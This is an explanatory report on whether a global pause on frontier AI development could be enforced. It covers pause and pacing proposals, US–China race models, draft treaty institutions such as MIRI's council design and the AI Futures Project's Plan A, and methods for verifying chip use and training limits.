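# Could a global pause on AI be enforced? International bodies, US chip controls and past restraint on technology

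## What would a global AI pause have to stop?

A global pause on artificial intelligence (AI) would halt, temporarily or indefinitely, the development of AI systems more capable than existing ones. It concerns frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose systems at a given time. The best-known proposals aim to delay superintelligence, meaning AI substantially better than humans at all cognitive tasks. Supporters mainly fear that people could lose control of such systems, though some also want time to deal with misuse, job losses or conflict between states.

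Companies first train a frontier AI model, then run it for customers. During training, a large cluster of specialised chips processes enormous quantities of text and other data and adjusts the billions of numbers that determine how the model behaves. A pause would stop companies from training stronger models and, in stricter versions, from doing the research that leads to them. People could keep using existing models.

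### Pausing, pacing and banning

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit, published an open letter calling for a six-month pause on training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model. More than 30,000 people signed it. In October 2025 the institute released a statement calling for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be done safely and the public strongly supports it. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a halt that would last until development is safe, potentially for decades.

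None of these is a permanent ban, because each comes with a date or a condition for ending. If a pause ends on a condition, somebody must decide when development may resume, even if the condition could take decades to meet. In *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, Carlsmith (2026) calls a plain halt "red-lighting" and the approval of further steps "green-lighting". Carlsmith argues that an international body would find green-lighting harder, because the body probably couldn't judge the safety of new systems unless its members shared algorithms and other secrets.

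Dario Amodei, who heads the AI company Anthropic, uses "pacing" to mean slowing the rate at which AI capabilities improve without halting training or research. Under his plan in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), companies would keep training models but take enough time to make them safe, and outside evaluators would confirm that they had. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei wrote that a pause remains "both infeasible and undesirable".

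Pacing sounds milder than a pause but is harder to define. Leicht (2026) complains in *Putting Pacing Into Practice* that no one knows what it would mean in practice. In *How to pace the US frontier*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) take it to mean moderating when AIs above a given capability level appear in a jurisdiction. Larsen and Dean (2026) propose a concrete version in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, in which companies would disclose how they use their chips and a rule would cap the share that goes to research on stronger capabilities. They roughly estimate that a 15% cap from January 2027 would cause a one-year delay in the "intelligence explosion", a runaway process in which AI rapidly improves AI.

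OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has suggested a different measure, pretraining loss, which shows how well a model predicts text after the first stage of training. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, points out that this figure does not depend on the second stage, reinforcement learning, in which models learn, among other things, to write code and solve science problems. Pacing AI development, rather than pausing it at a single limit that nobody crosses, requires a measure of speed that rivals accept, and they do not yet have one.

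A single company can also decide to wait. Parekh (2026) reports in the newsletter post *AI* that Anthropic has put off the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, and has set itself a 14-day wait before using a new frontier model to improve the next one. Such decisions don't bind rivals, who may carry on and advance the frontier anyway.

### Why most proposals act on chips

AI progress depends on chips, methods and skilled people. More chips allow larger training runs. Better methods, such as a more efficient model design or training recipe, let developers reach a given capability with less computation. Researchers call this algorithmic progress. Skilled people devise the methods and run the chip clusters. Data also matters, but it is about as hard to restrict as methods are.

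A method is information, so researchers who change employer or country take it with them. Secrecy offers limited protection. Katzke and Futerman note in *The Manhattan Trap* (2024) that key information leaked to the Soviet Union even from the Manhattan Project, the wartime US programme to build an atomic bomb.

Chips are easier to control, for reasons that *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) sets out. Large-scale training often takes thousands of chips in a data centre that uses a lot of power, which makes it easier for outsiders to detect. Chips are physical objects, so suppliers can withhold them. Regulators can count them and work out their computing power. A few firms dominate several steps in making them, including design, fabrication and extreme ultraviolet lithography, which prints the finest circuit patterns. Scher and colleagues add that AI chips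 are expensive and specialised, which makes it practical to track them without policing ordinary computers.

AI could still advance under chip controls. Carlsmith argues that as methods improve, any computing power that escapes the restrictions becomes more potent, and that research on algorithms is much harder to monitor than chips. Scher and colleagues would therefore restrict some research as well as large training runs.

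Skilled labour has also begun to depend on chips, as models take on part of the researchers' work. According to Amodei, AI has advanced drastically faster since about the summer of 2026, mainly because of its growing ability to build the next generation of AI. A rule that covered only training runs would therefore leave a gap, since a company could still use its existing models to invent better methods. Chip controls would restrict more of AI research than before, but inspectors would have to find out what the chips were doing as well as how many there were.

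### Measuring a training run

Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. The usual unit is the FLOP, one floating-point operation, such as an addition or multiplication of two decimal numbers. Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, a study for the European Commission's research centre, calculate it by multiplying the number of chips by their peak speed, the length of the run and the share of that speed the chips really achieve. Rearranging their equation gives the length of the run:

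T = C / (N × R × U)

- T is the training time in seconds.
- C is the training compute, the total number of operations.
- N is the number of chips.
- R is the peak number of operations per second that one chip can perform. For Nvidia's H100, a common yardstick, it is about 990 trillion at 16-bit precision. Computing power equal to one such chip is one H100-equivalent. With less precise 8-bit numbers the speed roughly doubles.
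- U is the share of peak capacity in use. It typically lies between 20% and 60% for language models, because chips spend part of their time waiting for data or for earlier calculations to finish.

Meta, for example, trained its Llama 3.1 405B model on 16,384 H100s. Erben and colleagues put its training compute at about 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP using a second method, which multiplies six by the number of active parameters (the model's adjustable numbers) and the number of tokens (the fragments of text it learns from). A more detailed count was about 6% higher. If the chips ran at 40% of capacity, the formula gives a training time of about 68 days, in line with the two to four months that such runs usually take. With 1,000 chips, the same run would take about three years. A chip shortage therefore delays training, unless better methods reduce C or better chips raise R.

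Lawmakers can also set a compute threshold, an amount of training compute above which a rule applies. The EU's AI Act sets one at 10²⁵ FLOP, above which it presumes that a general-purpose model may pose systemic risk and places extra duties on its provider. Scher and colleagues would prohibit new training above 10²⁴ FLOP, which Meta's cluster could perform in under two days at the same 40%.

Training compute is an imperfect proxy for capability, and it is getting worse. Erben and colleagues find that capability has become less closely linked to the compute used in the first training stage, partly because newer models gain ability by computing for longer when they answer a question, and partly because developers train them on data generated by other models. They still consider it the best proxy available before a model is in use, since developers can estimate it in advance and outsiders can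 check it without seeing trade secrets.

### The fear of stopping alone

A developer may want everyone to stop but keep going because its competitors haven't stopped. In July 2026, 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier*, a statement that every company and country is under intense competitive pressure not to slow down unilaterally. Scher and colleagues estimated in 2025 that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company might catch up in around six months, and that a pause by both countries without global enforcement would probably last a couple of years before someone else caught up. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, thinks a safe transition needs many years of slowdown, far more than the US lead over China would allow.

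This problem has two versions in game theory, the mathematical study of strategic choice. *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025) models two countries racing to develop AI that can replace human thinking in most economic and military tasks, and assumes that one of them will get there first. Each country chooses either a baseline pace or an accelerated one that neglects risk. The first to succeed receives a payoff A, and the other receives a smaller payoff B. If both choose the same pace, each has an even chance of being first. If only one accelerates, the other's chance falls to x. If either accelerates, both payoffs fall by c, which represents the shared danger.

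A country that accelerates against a cautious rival thus gains (0.5 − x) × (A − B) and loses c. The table uses A = 10, B = 2 and x = 0.25, which makes the gain 2. The figures are illustrative, and only their order matters. Country 1's payoff comes first in each pair.

| Choices | Small shared danger (c = 1) | Large shared danger (c = 4) |
|---|---|---|
| Both hold back | 6, 6 | 6, 6 |
| Country 1 holds back, country 2 races | 3, 7 | 0, 4 |
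| Country 1 races, country 2 holds back | 7, 3 | 4, 0 |
| Both race | 5, 5 | 2, 2 |

If the danger is small, the countries face a prisoner's dilemma. Each does better by racing, whether its rival holds back (7 against 6) or races (5 against 3), so both race and get 5 each instead of the 6 they would get if both held back. If the danger is large, they face an assurance problem, also known as a trust dilemma. Each does better by holding back if its rival holds back (6 against 4), and by racing if its rival races (2 against 0). Both outcomes are stable, and which one occurs depends on what each country believes the other will do. Holding back in this model means slower development. A full halt would change the payoffs, since neither country would receive A or B while it lasted, but the same two orderings of payoffs can arise.

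Katzke and Futerman argue from the racers' own premises that the United States and China face the assurance problem. They reason that a race makes sense only if superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage. But in that case a nuclear-armed rival has reason to attack the project before it succeeds, a loss of control would threaten the developer along with everyone else, and the few people in charge of the system could dominate their own country. Both states should therefore prefer that nobody builds superintelligence.

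Fear of a rival can still drive governments to build superintelligence. In an example from Katzke and Futerman, the United States sees a 10% chance of losing control if it builds superintelligence, and a 20% chance that China will build it if the United States does not. It considers the two outcomes equally bad, so it builds. By the same reasoning, an agreement that pushed the 20% below 10% would reverse the decision, even if neither government changed its mind about anything else.

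The argument's weak point is its premise that governments see the danger. In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) ask how bad an uncontrolled superintelligence must look, compared with the value of winning safely, before a state would rather pause. They assume a 15% risk of catastrophe when the winner has raced. Under their formulas, evenly matched rivals in a winner-takes-all contest with little technological uncertainty both race if the perceived harm is less than about 1.6 times the value of winning. Between 1.6 and about 8.9 times, each will pause if the other does, and above 8.9 times, each would pause even alone.

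The two states have different thresholds for pausing when one is ahead. Suppose the stronger state would win 88% of the time if both made the same choice. Under the formulas, it would pause once the cost passes about 1.4, even if its rival races, while the weaker state would keep racing until the cost reaches about 3.6. The weaker state is harder to persuade because a pause by the leader is its best chance to overtake.

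These thresholds come from a one-off game between two states that agree on the danger, and Roussel and colleagues expect that more players would leave less room for a pause. The models cannot show which game is under way. It is also unclear whether both countries think they are in a race. According to *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026), only Washington appears so far to promote the idea of a race to superintelligence.

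The remedy depends on which model applies. In an assurance problem, states need good evidence that others are holding back. In a prisoner's dilemma, that evidence is not enough, and someone must also make racing unprofitable or impossible. The usual threat of later retaliation for cheating is weaker here than in most rivalries. Abraham and colleagues treat the arrival of such an AI as an event that ends the game, and in their model cooperation gets harder to sustain as that event becomes more likely in any given round.

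### Two routes to a pause

Governments could sign an agreement, of which several drafts exist, and have an international body check compliance and respond to violations. Alternatively, the United States could use its hold on the chip supply chain to press other countries to halt, whether or not they had agreed to. The two approaches can be combined, since a state that controls supply can offer chips to countries that join a treaty and withhold them from those that refuse. Nobody has yet halted AI development by either means, so the main evidence on both is historical: arms and environmental treaties, attempts to control other technologies through their supply, and cases in which scientists or states held back without a treaty.

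## What kinds of international body have been proposed?

Scher and colleagues wrote the most detailed draft treaty for a pause. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit in Berkeley, California, released it in November 2025, and it appeared in conference proceedings in 2026. It has fifteen articles, including voting rules, a budget and a term of office for its chief official, so readers can tell who would decide what. Most rival proposals include a limit or a prohibition but give much less detail about the body that would apply it.

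### A council of two

The treaty is meant to stop anyone from building superintelligence, which it defines as an AI able to plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. Because nobody can safely test for that, the treaty treats any AI development that breaks its limits without authorisation as an attempt to build superintelligence, whatever the developer intended. The limits cover large training runs, large clusters of chips and some research.

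An Executive Council governs the agreement. Its first and perhaps only members are the United States and China. The council sets policy, adopts the budget, approves challenge inspections (short-notice inspections of suspected sites) and appoints the Director-General of a Coalition Technical Body. The Technical Body tracks chips, checks what they are used for, controls research and pools information. Its Director-General serves for four years, renewable once, and the council can recall them.

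The council acts by consensus, so a proposal fails if either country opposes it. Each country can also veto the Technical Body's decisions. According to MIRI's *Summary* of the draft, American and Chinese inspectors on site would have to approve even the medium-sized training runs that the treaty permits.

Emergencies follow a faster procedure. If researchers discovered a method that made small training runs dangerous, for example, the Director-General could immediately lower the compute threshold. The Director-General could also change the size of chip cluster that needs monitoring or the boundaries of restricted research. Any such change would lapse after thirty days unless the council approved it. It is unclear from the text whether one country could use its general veto before then.

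Requiring consensus protects each rival from the other, but it also keeps existing rules in force when they disagree, even if those rules have become too weak. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that better methods cut the computation needed for a given capability to about a third each year. If that trend continued through a two-year deadlock, a training run at the legal limit could produce a model that would have needed about nine times as much computation at the start. The treaty's research restrictions are meant to slow this trend and would stay in force during a deadlock, but they also need updating, for instance when someone finds a promising approach the drafters had not anticipated.

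All other countries would join without a seat on the council. The council could invite some of them to its debates and share sensitive information with them, but they would not vote, even on amendments to the treaty. They would get a review conference every three years, the right to request a challenge inspection, and posts in the division that controls research. Only council members would pay for the regular budget. Since the council would adopt that budget by consensus, either power could also hold it up.

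An international agreement on AI would need to treat Taiwan separately, because Taiwan makes most of the world's AI chips but China claims it as Chinese territory and would be very unlikely to accept it as a fellow signatory. Scher and colleagues suggest following a precedent from nuclear arms control. Taiwan is not a party to the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), which limits the spread of nuclear weapons, but it considers itself bound by the treaty's principles. Under a three-way agreement with the United States and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), it also admits IAEA inspectors, who check that civilian nuclear material is not diverted to weapons. Taiwan could make a similar declaration about AI and accept inspections of its industry.

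The precedent only partly applies. Taiwan was never central to the nuclear supply chain, but under this treaty it would accept limits on its most important industry without a say in setting them. Article I also reserves the most sensitive chip-making for parties to the agreement, so the text would have to count Taiwan as a party or exempt it.

MIRI does not expect governments to adopt all this at once, and suggests a path in stages:

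1. The United States and China jointly promise not to use AI for purposes such as cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. Both start tracking chips and research at home and begin work on verification methods.
2. They open secure lines between senior officials, disclose information about their most capable systems and give notice of major training runs.
3. They negotiate limits on training, test inspection methods together and turn the results into a treaty.
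4. Other countries join, and the members try to persuade those that hold out.

Arms control has usually advanced by such steps, and the early ones require little of either government. But the process can be slow: START I, the 1991 US–Soviet treaty on long-range nuclear weapons, took nine years of intermittent negotiation. Meanwhile, nothing in the first two stages would stop companies from training stronger models. Scher and colleagues warn that the longer an agreement takes, the further chips will spread and the harder verification may become. MIRI hopes that a crisis, a near miss or a surge of public support would make governments move much faster than usual.

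### Where the parts come from

Scher and colleagues model their council on the IAEA's Board of Governors and their challenge inspections on those of the Chemical Weapons Convention, which the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) implements. The IAEA and the OPCW each have an assembly of all member states that meets every year, a smaller council that supervises the work between meetings, and a permanent staff that carries out inspections. When IAEA inspectors find that a state has broken its commitments, they report it through the Director General to the Board, which can refer the case to the UN Security Council.

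| | IAEA | OPCW | MIRI draft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assembly of all members | Yearly | Yearly | Review conference every three years |
| Council | 35 states: the outgoing Board picks 13 and the assembly elects 22 | 41 states, which the assembly elects by region for two years | The United States and China at first |
| How the council decides | Simple majority on most matters, two-thirds on the budget | Two-thirds of all council members on matters of substance | Consensus |
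| Who pays | All members | All members | Council members |
| Can one state block a decision? | No | No | Yes, either power |

MIRI's draft has a council and staff similar to the IAEA's, but no yearly assembly and no majority voting. This limits what the council can do about its own members. The IAEA's Board can vote against a state that sits on it, and no state has a veto until the case reaches the Security Council. MIRI's council would also arbitrate disputes, so if the United States accused China of cheating, China would be one of the two states deciding the case.

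Under MIRI's proposal, the council must approve challenge inspections and acts by consensus, so on a plain reading either power could also refuse an inspection of its own sites. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, by contrast, a challenge inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of the Executive Council vote within twelve hours to stop it.

The drafters fill this gap with a third model, the bilateral treaties between the United States and the Soviet Union, which had no central agency. Under the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles and under START I, each side checked the other with its own satellites and visiting inspectors, and a joint commission met to discuss complaints. The United States and China would likewise use their own intelligence services to verify compliance, alongside the Technical Body, and either could conclude that the other was cheating without a ruling from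 the council.

The council would mainly be a place for two governments to bargain, with a shared technical staff. Its rules would bind the other parties more firmly than they would bind the two powers that make them. It is uncertain how well any of these models would work for AI. *International AI Institutions*, a literature review of such models from the Institute for Law & AI, leaves the effectiveness of each to further research.

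### Limits first, institutions later

In 2023 Andrea Miotti and Akash Wasil proposed a treaty that would set a worldwide cap on the computing power anyone may use to develop an AI system. It also included emergency plans, protection for whistleblowers and a commitment to negotiate an international agency later to enforce the cap. In nuclear diplomacy the agency came before the treaty. Governments agreed on the IAEA's statute in 1956, and the NPT took effect in 1970.

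Miotti now leads ControlAI, a group that campaigns for governments to ban superintelligence. In *A Narrow Path* (2024), Miotti and colleagues outlined a fuller set of institutions, including an international commission to oversee AI, a joint research laboratory and a tribunal. A separate tribunal would prevent a council's members from judging their own cases, if the United States and China accepted its rulings.

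The Existential Risk Observatory, a Dutch non-profit, prefers oversight that can lead to a pause. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) recommends a treaty with a compute threshold above which developers would have to pass audits of their models, security and management. An international network of national AI safety institutes would supervise the audits and could halt development if it found the risk unacceptable.

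Building on the existing institutes would be quicker than setting up a new organisation. The paper lists institutes or similar bodies in the United Kingdom, the United States, the European Union, Japan, Singapore, France and Canada. It does not list one in China, and most of the institutes test models and give advice rather than regulate companies. A treaty would have to give them legal powers in their own countries and add a Chinese counterpart that the others trusted.

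### Plan A: transparency without a regulator

The AI Futures Project, a research group known for its forecasts, proposes a US–China deal with no central regulator. The deal, called Plan A in *AI 2040* (Kokotajlo, Larsen and colleagues, 2026), would delay superintelligence until about 2040. Training would stop everywhere for a time and resume after long negotiations (*A short summary of AI 2040*). The two countries would then together raise a shared ceiling on AI capabilities, with a second pause in the mid-2030s at about the level of the best human experts.

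Under the plan described in *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, each country would regulate its own companies, and everyone could check what the others were doing. Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the plan's designers, compares this to the working relationship between Washington and Moscow during the Second World War, when staff on both sides were in constant touch, rather than to a signed list of rules. There would be no large common budget. According to the interview summary, the first verification hardware would cost single-digit billions of dollars, and later costs would be perhaps 0.1–1% of the price of each new data centre.

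The main mechanism for settling the rules would be what the project calls total research transparency, according to Cotra (2026) in *Total research transparency would be nice*. Everyone else could see roughly anything that an AI researcher in one company can see, such as training code or the design of a model. Countries that disliked what they saw would raise their objections and perhaps agree on a ban.

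In one episode of the scenario, a Chinese company makes progress in 2031 on models that keep learning while in use. Chinese regulators consider this acceptable, but American regulators want a ban. The US president calls Xi Jinping, and after bargaining and threats, Xi agrees to a ban if the United States adopts one too. In the scenario, a practice generally ends everywhere once a majority of nations, "weighted by bargaining clout", consider it unsafe.

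That phrase drew the sharpest objection to the plan. The blog post *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* argues that states sign agreements to replace contests of strength with a narrower procedure, as members of the World Trade Organization did for trade disputes. Under Plan A, each power could also cripple the other's AI industry by destroying its data centres, so a government would want to know how the two would settle disagreements before it accepted that risk. The post argues that the lack of a procedure is probably not an oversight, because any rule that suited Washington would tend to be unacceptable to Beijing, and neither would give third countries the deciding vote.

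One of the plan's authors replied that the team had debated how much structure to impose and would welcome a better design, but still considered transparency with case-by-case bargaining a clear improvement on the present. The reply is partly right, since governments that can see each other's research have less to fear from secret projects. But it doesn't address the point about adoption, because a government must judge the deal before it has seen how the bargaining goes.

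A deadlock between the powers would mostly let research continue under Plan A but mostly hold it back under MIRI's draft. Under Plan A, a new research method stays legal until countries agree to ban it, although the ceiling on capabilities would presumably stay where it was. Under MIRI's draft, training runs above a modest size may use only methods on an approved list, so a new method is forbidden in those runs until the Technical Body adds it to the list.

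The AI Futures Project is open to either design. On 1 December 2026, Lifland urged a halt to AI research and development as soon as possible, followed by negotiations for either Plan A or "Plan S", the project's name for a full stop. For Plan S, Lifland points to MIRI's draft.

### Two votes or 193?

One argument for a small council is that few countries could build superintelligence. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (2025) estimates that the United States controls about 75% of the world's AI computing power. China is the only other country near the frontier, so a deal between the two would cover most of what a pause has to stop. Scher and colleagues add that an agreement is easier to adjust when fewer parties must consent.

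If each council member had a one-in-ten chance of opposing a proposal, independently of the others, a council of two that required consensus would adopt it 81% of the time, a council of five 59%, and a council of 41, the size of the OPCW's, about 1%. Real governments don't decide independently, but consensus still gets harder as a council grows. Large bodies therefore tend to vote by majority, and the two leading powers have the most reason to refuse majority voting.

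Universal bodies are also slow to start. UN members committed to a global dialogue on AI governance in 2024, and its first session took place in Geneva in July 2026. Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (2026) describes it as the first international AI forum to include all 193 member states. Convening this forum for discussion took about two years, and creating a body that can halt training would be much harder.

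But a pause would also depend on countries other than the United States and China. Taiwan's TSMC makes most AI chips, using machines that only the Dutch company ASML produces. Taiwan and the Netherlands would have to cooperate from the first day, and both could ask for something in return. MIRI's draft allows for this by leaving the council open to states with particular leverage over AI, but each new member would get a veto.

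States have rejected unequal treaties before. India never joined the NPT, which recognises five nuclear powers and bars all other members from having nuclear weapons. Indian governments called the treaty discriminatory, and India built nuclear weapons. MIRI's council would treat states even more unequally, because every IAEA member at least has a vote in the agency's yearly assembly.

Similar complaints about AI are common. A Fudan University text on China's plan for global AI governance lists having too little say in international rule-making among the handicaps of developing countries. *The World Must Decide How to Govern AI*, a commentary in Tech Policy Press, warns that institutions created only in Washington and allied forums would serve their members and "leave everyone else managing the consequences". The commentary is about a Western group, but a country with no vote in a US–China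 council would have the same grievance.

China would find it awkward to rule on other countries' AI jointly with the United States in a two-seat council, because it presents itself as a champion of the developing world. Its Global AI Governance Initiative of 2023 calls for all countries to have equal rights to develop and use AI, and in July 2025 it proposed a global AI cooperation organisation, which MIRI's *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026) cites. But the council would give China a position it shared only with the United States, whereas three other countries also hold a veto in the UN Security Council.

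Supporters of a two-power deal answer that other countries would gain from it. The blogger Scott Alexander, who contributed some of the writing to Plan A, suggests in *Introducing Plan A* (2026) that these countries could join as observers with almost no vote. In return for following the rules, they would get data centres on their territory, access to the AIs and a share of the wealth. Alexander adds, speaking only for himself, that their consent is not strictly necessary because no other country can do much with AI. This overlooks Dutch and Taiwanese control over the chip supply chain, though it may be true of building frontier models.

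An international body could give other countries a say without giving each a veto. Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* concerns joint development of AI rather than a pause, but its preferred model, the satellite organisation Intelsat, worked this way. Intelsat's members had votes in proportion to their stake in the system, which gave the United States great influence without letting it decide alone. In a pause body, votes in proportion to computing power would give the United States control, so negotiators would have to agree on a different formula.

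Countries could also take part as inspectors. The Lowy Institute's *AI needs trust* (2026) proposes that Australia provide verification, although Beijing might not regard a close American ally as neutral. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative would rather have middle powers build advanced AI together, so that they do not depend on the two leading countries. This might give them a say in negotiations, but it would also create another frontier project that a pause would have to stop.

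None of this would prevent a deadlock between Washington and Beijing, because neither would let others outvote it on a matter of national security. But negotiators can settle in advance which rule applies while the two disagree. Chemical weapons inspections, for example, go ahead unless a large majority objects. Under MIRI's emergency changes, a stricter limit would lapse after thirty days unless both powers voted to keep it. If the changes followed the same principle as the inspections, the limit would stay in force until both voted to lift it. This would give the Director-General a great deal of power, and each government would have to trust an official it could not remove alone, since recall also takes both votes.

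## Could inspectors detect a violation?

Governments are more likely to keep to a pause if they can tell whether their rivals are complying. Checking this is called verification. Under the draft by Scher and colleagues, inspectors and national authorities would count existing chips, track new ones from the factory, gather large clusters into declared sites, check what the chips there are running, and look for undeclared sites.

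### The limits that inspectors would check

The draft bans new training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP and bans further training of existing models above 10²³ FLOP. By mid-2025 developers had trained between 50 and 100 models with more than 10²⁴ FLOP and had released many of them openly. Nobody can recall the released models, but a limit on further training would stop large improvements to them. Anyone planning a run of more than 10²² FLOP would have to report it in advance, hand over the code and data for review, and wait for approval. Smaller runs would need no permission.

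Any cluster with more computing power than 16 H100 chips would also have to be in a declared site that inspectors monitor. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so few individuals own that many.

The formula for training time, T = C / (N × R × U), shows how these limits fit together. At 40% use, 16 H100s perform 16 × 990 trillion × 0.4, or about 6.3 × 10¹⁵ operations a second. At that speed they need:

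- about 18 days to reach 10²² FLOP
- about six months to reach 10²³ FLOP
- about five years to reach 10²⁴ FLOP.

Scher and colleagues get one week for the first figure and two years for the last, because they assume 8-bit numbers and 50% use.

The cluster limit is low enough to make the largest banned runs impractical on unmonitored chips, but too high to enforce the other two thresholds. Someone with 16 chips could pass the reporting threshold in under three weeks, and could break the rule on existing models after six months, without owning a cluster that inspectors monitor. Scher and colleagues mention lowering the limit to eight chips as a possible revision. That would double the time needed to reach each threshold, but authorities would have many more owners to find.

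### Counting chips and tracking new ones

Each country would have 120 days to find its clusters and send the Coalition Technical Body a register of their locations, chip types and serial numbers. The country would then update the register every 90 days and give 14 days' notice before moving any AI chips. Officials would also witness the destruction of broken chips, so that nobody could write them off and repair them later.

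Governments can do much of the detection work with ordinary legal powers. They can require owners to report, obtain manufacturers' sales records, interview the technicians who build data centres and send police to suspicious addresses. Foreign inspectors would accompany them, since neither the United States nor China would accept the other's word.

The draft's appendix gives a slower timetable than the treaty text. Authorities would begin monitoring clusters above 10,000 H100-equivalents on the first day, those above 1,000 by day 10 and those above 100 by day 100. Finding the remaining clusters, down to 16 H100-equivalents, would take until the second year. If that is realistic, even honest governments would miss the 120-day deadline for their smallest clusters.

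Sales records would give inspectors a good start. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) cites figures from the research group Epoch AI, which traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. Epoch attributes about 1.1 million of the remaining 4.5 million to China, and the others belong to smaller companies or to owners it could not identify. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that investigators could trace much of this remainder too, leaving on the order of a million chips unaccounted for. Finding where the chips are is harder than finding who owns them. Epoch has identified the buildings that house only about 15% of the chips, though it looked only for large sites.

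New chips are easier to follow because few factories make them. Scher (2025) guesses in *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?* that about three factories produce the main processor for nearly all AI chips. Three companies make the fast memory these chips need. Inspectors would follow each chip from fabrication through packaging and assembly to installation at a declared site. Any factory they could not monitor would have to stop making AI chips.

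Software could help confirm where a chip is. A server at a known location sends the chip a coded question and times the reply. Since no signal travels faster than light, the delay sets a maximum distance between the two. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) reports an estimate that a network of several dozen such servers would cost less than $1 million over several years. The method is mainly useful for chips whose owners cooperate.

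If tracking works, the search for hidden chips gets easier with time. Koopmanschap and Barten point out that inspectors would then need to find only the chips that existed when the agreement began. AI chips typically last a few years, so a hidden stock that nobody could replenish would wear out.

### Checking what declared chips are doing

Large data centres could stay where they are and in private hands. Owners of smaller clusters would move their chips into shared sites and use them remotely, as cloud customers already do. It is harder to distinguish permitted work, such as running an existing chatbot, from forbidden training.

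One approach is to limit the speed of connections between groups of chips. Chips training a large model together constantly exchange data, far more than chips running a finished model do. If the connections are slow enough, the chips can still run a chatbot, but large-scale training becomes impractical. This limit becomes less effective as training methods need less communication. According to Ansari, start-ups have already trained models with up to 10 billion parameters across continents at ordinary internet speeds. The draft would restrict research into such methods.

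Inspectors could also measure power use. Ansari cites software that recognised AI training with 95% accuracy across ten model designs, but only where the operators were cooperating. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (2026) tested detection rules on five workloads that were not training, and every rule misclassified all five as training in at least 97% of the recordings. Inspectors can therefore use power readings to decide where to look, but not to prove that training is taking place. More precise measurement is still at the laboratory stage. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026) relies on readings from an Nvidia H200 fitted with current sensors.

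A more thorough method is to have operators declare their work and then check a sample of it. Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026), in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, describe a device for this purpose, which would work as follows:

1. The device sits on every connection between a data centre and the outside world. It computes a short digital fingerprint of all data that passes through and sends only the fingerprints to the inspectors.
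2. The operator keeps the data itself.
3. Inspectors later pick fingerprints at random, and the operator must produce the matching data in a secure facility.
4. Computers there rerun the work and check that it gives the declared result, without showing trade secrets to the inspectors.

Inspectors can check a random sample of records instead of all of them. If a share p of the records is false and they check k records at random, the chance of catching at least one false record is 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ. If one record in a thousand is false, 3,200 checks give a 96% chance.

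Cankaya and colleagues have specified the device but not yet built it. They expect a small team could build a demonstration version in a few months. The device would make it hard to get the results of secret work out of a site, but would not directly prevent the work. It would need guards or cameras to make sure no other connection exists. It would also need reruns to match the original computation closely, which is difficult because AI computations do not always give exactly the same output twice.

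Mathematical proofs could in principle replace some of these reruns, since a chip owner could prove that a computation followed the rules without revealing it. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (2026) measures the overhead of such proofs for running models, light fine-tuning and small-scale training, and lists seven problems that researchers must solve before the proofs are practical.

Ansari rates 20 hardware-related mechanisms by how ready they are. The table gives the ratings that matter most for inspectors.

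| Tool | What it can do | Readiness |
|---|---|---|
| On-site inspection | Count chips and confirm that they are off | Usable now |
| Power monitoring | Reveal large computing sites | Usable now for rough detection |
| Cloud companies' records | Show who rents chips and for how long | Usable now, but misses privately held chips |
| Chip registry | Follow each chip from factory to disposal | Near-term |
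| Location checks by software | Confirm roughly where a chip is | Near-term |
| Metering on the chip | Count the operations a chip performs | Needs research: 18 months to 4 years to develop, then 4 years to spread |
| Proof of training | Show how a developer trained a model | Needs research |
| Shared cryptographic keys | Let a large run start only if several governments approve | Speculative |

The tools that would allow detailed checks without constant visits are the least ready, so for now inspectors would have to rely mostly on their own presence, cameras and seals. Nuclear inspectors work in a similar way, and the IAEA has more than 1,400 surveillance cameras and 23,000 seals in place. Ansari argues that AI verification should aim, as nuclear inspection does, to ensure that tampering leaves evidence, because nobody can make hardware that a determined state cannot tamper with.

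If inspectors could not confirm what a group of chips was doing, the draft would require the owner to switch them off, and inspectors would check that they stayed off. Koopmanschap and Barten therefore consider this part of verification technically solvable, since switching chips off works even when more sophisticated methods fail. But it would be expensive, because without better tools, inspectors might have to shut down much of the hardware that runs today's AI, which the draft promises people can keep using. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) finds that a pause is sustainable only if the monitoring needed to deter secret advances costs no more than either country gains from cooperating.

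The draft allows more automated checks and less physical access at sensitive sites, such as military and intelligence data centres. This makes the draft easier for governments to accept, but a rival would probably suspect these sites first.

### Looking for undeclared sites

Koopmanschap and Barten divide verification into three problems: preventing the use of declared chips to break the rules, keeping new chips within the system, and finding hidden chips. They compare eight proposals and find that most of the attention goes to declared chips. For each policy, they look for an "enforcement breaking point", the compute threshold or facility size at which the policy stops working.

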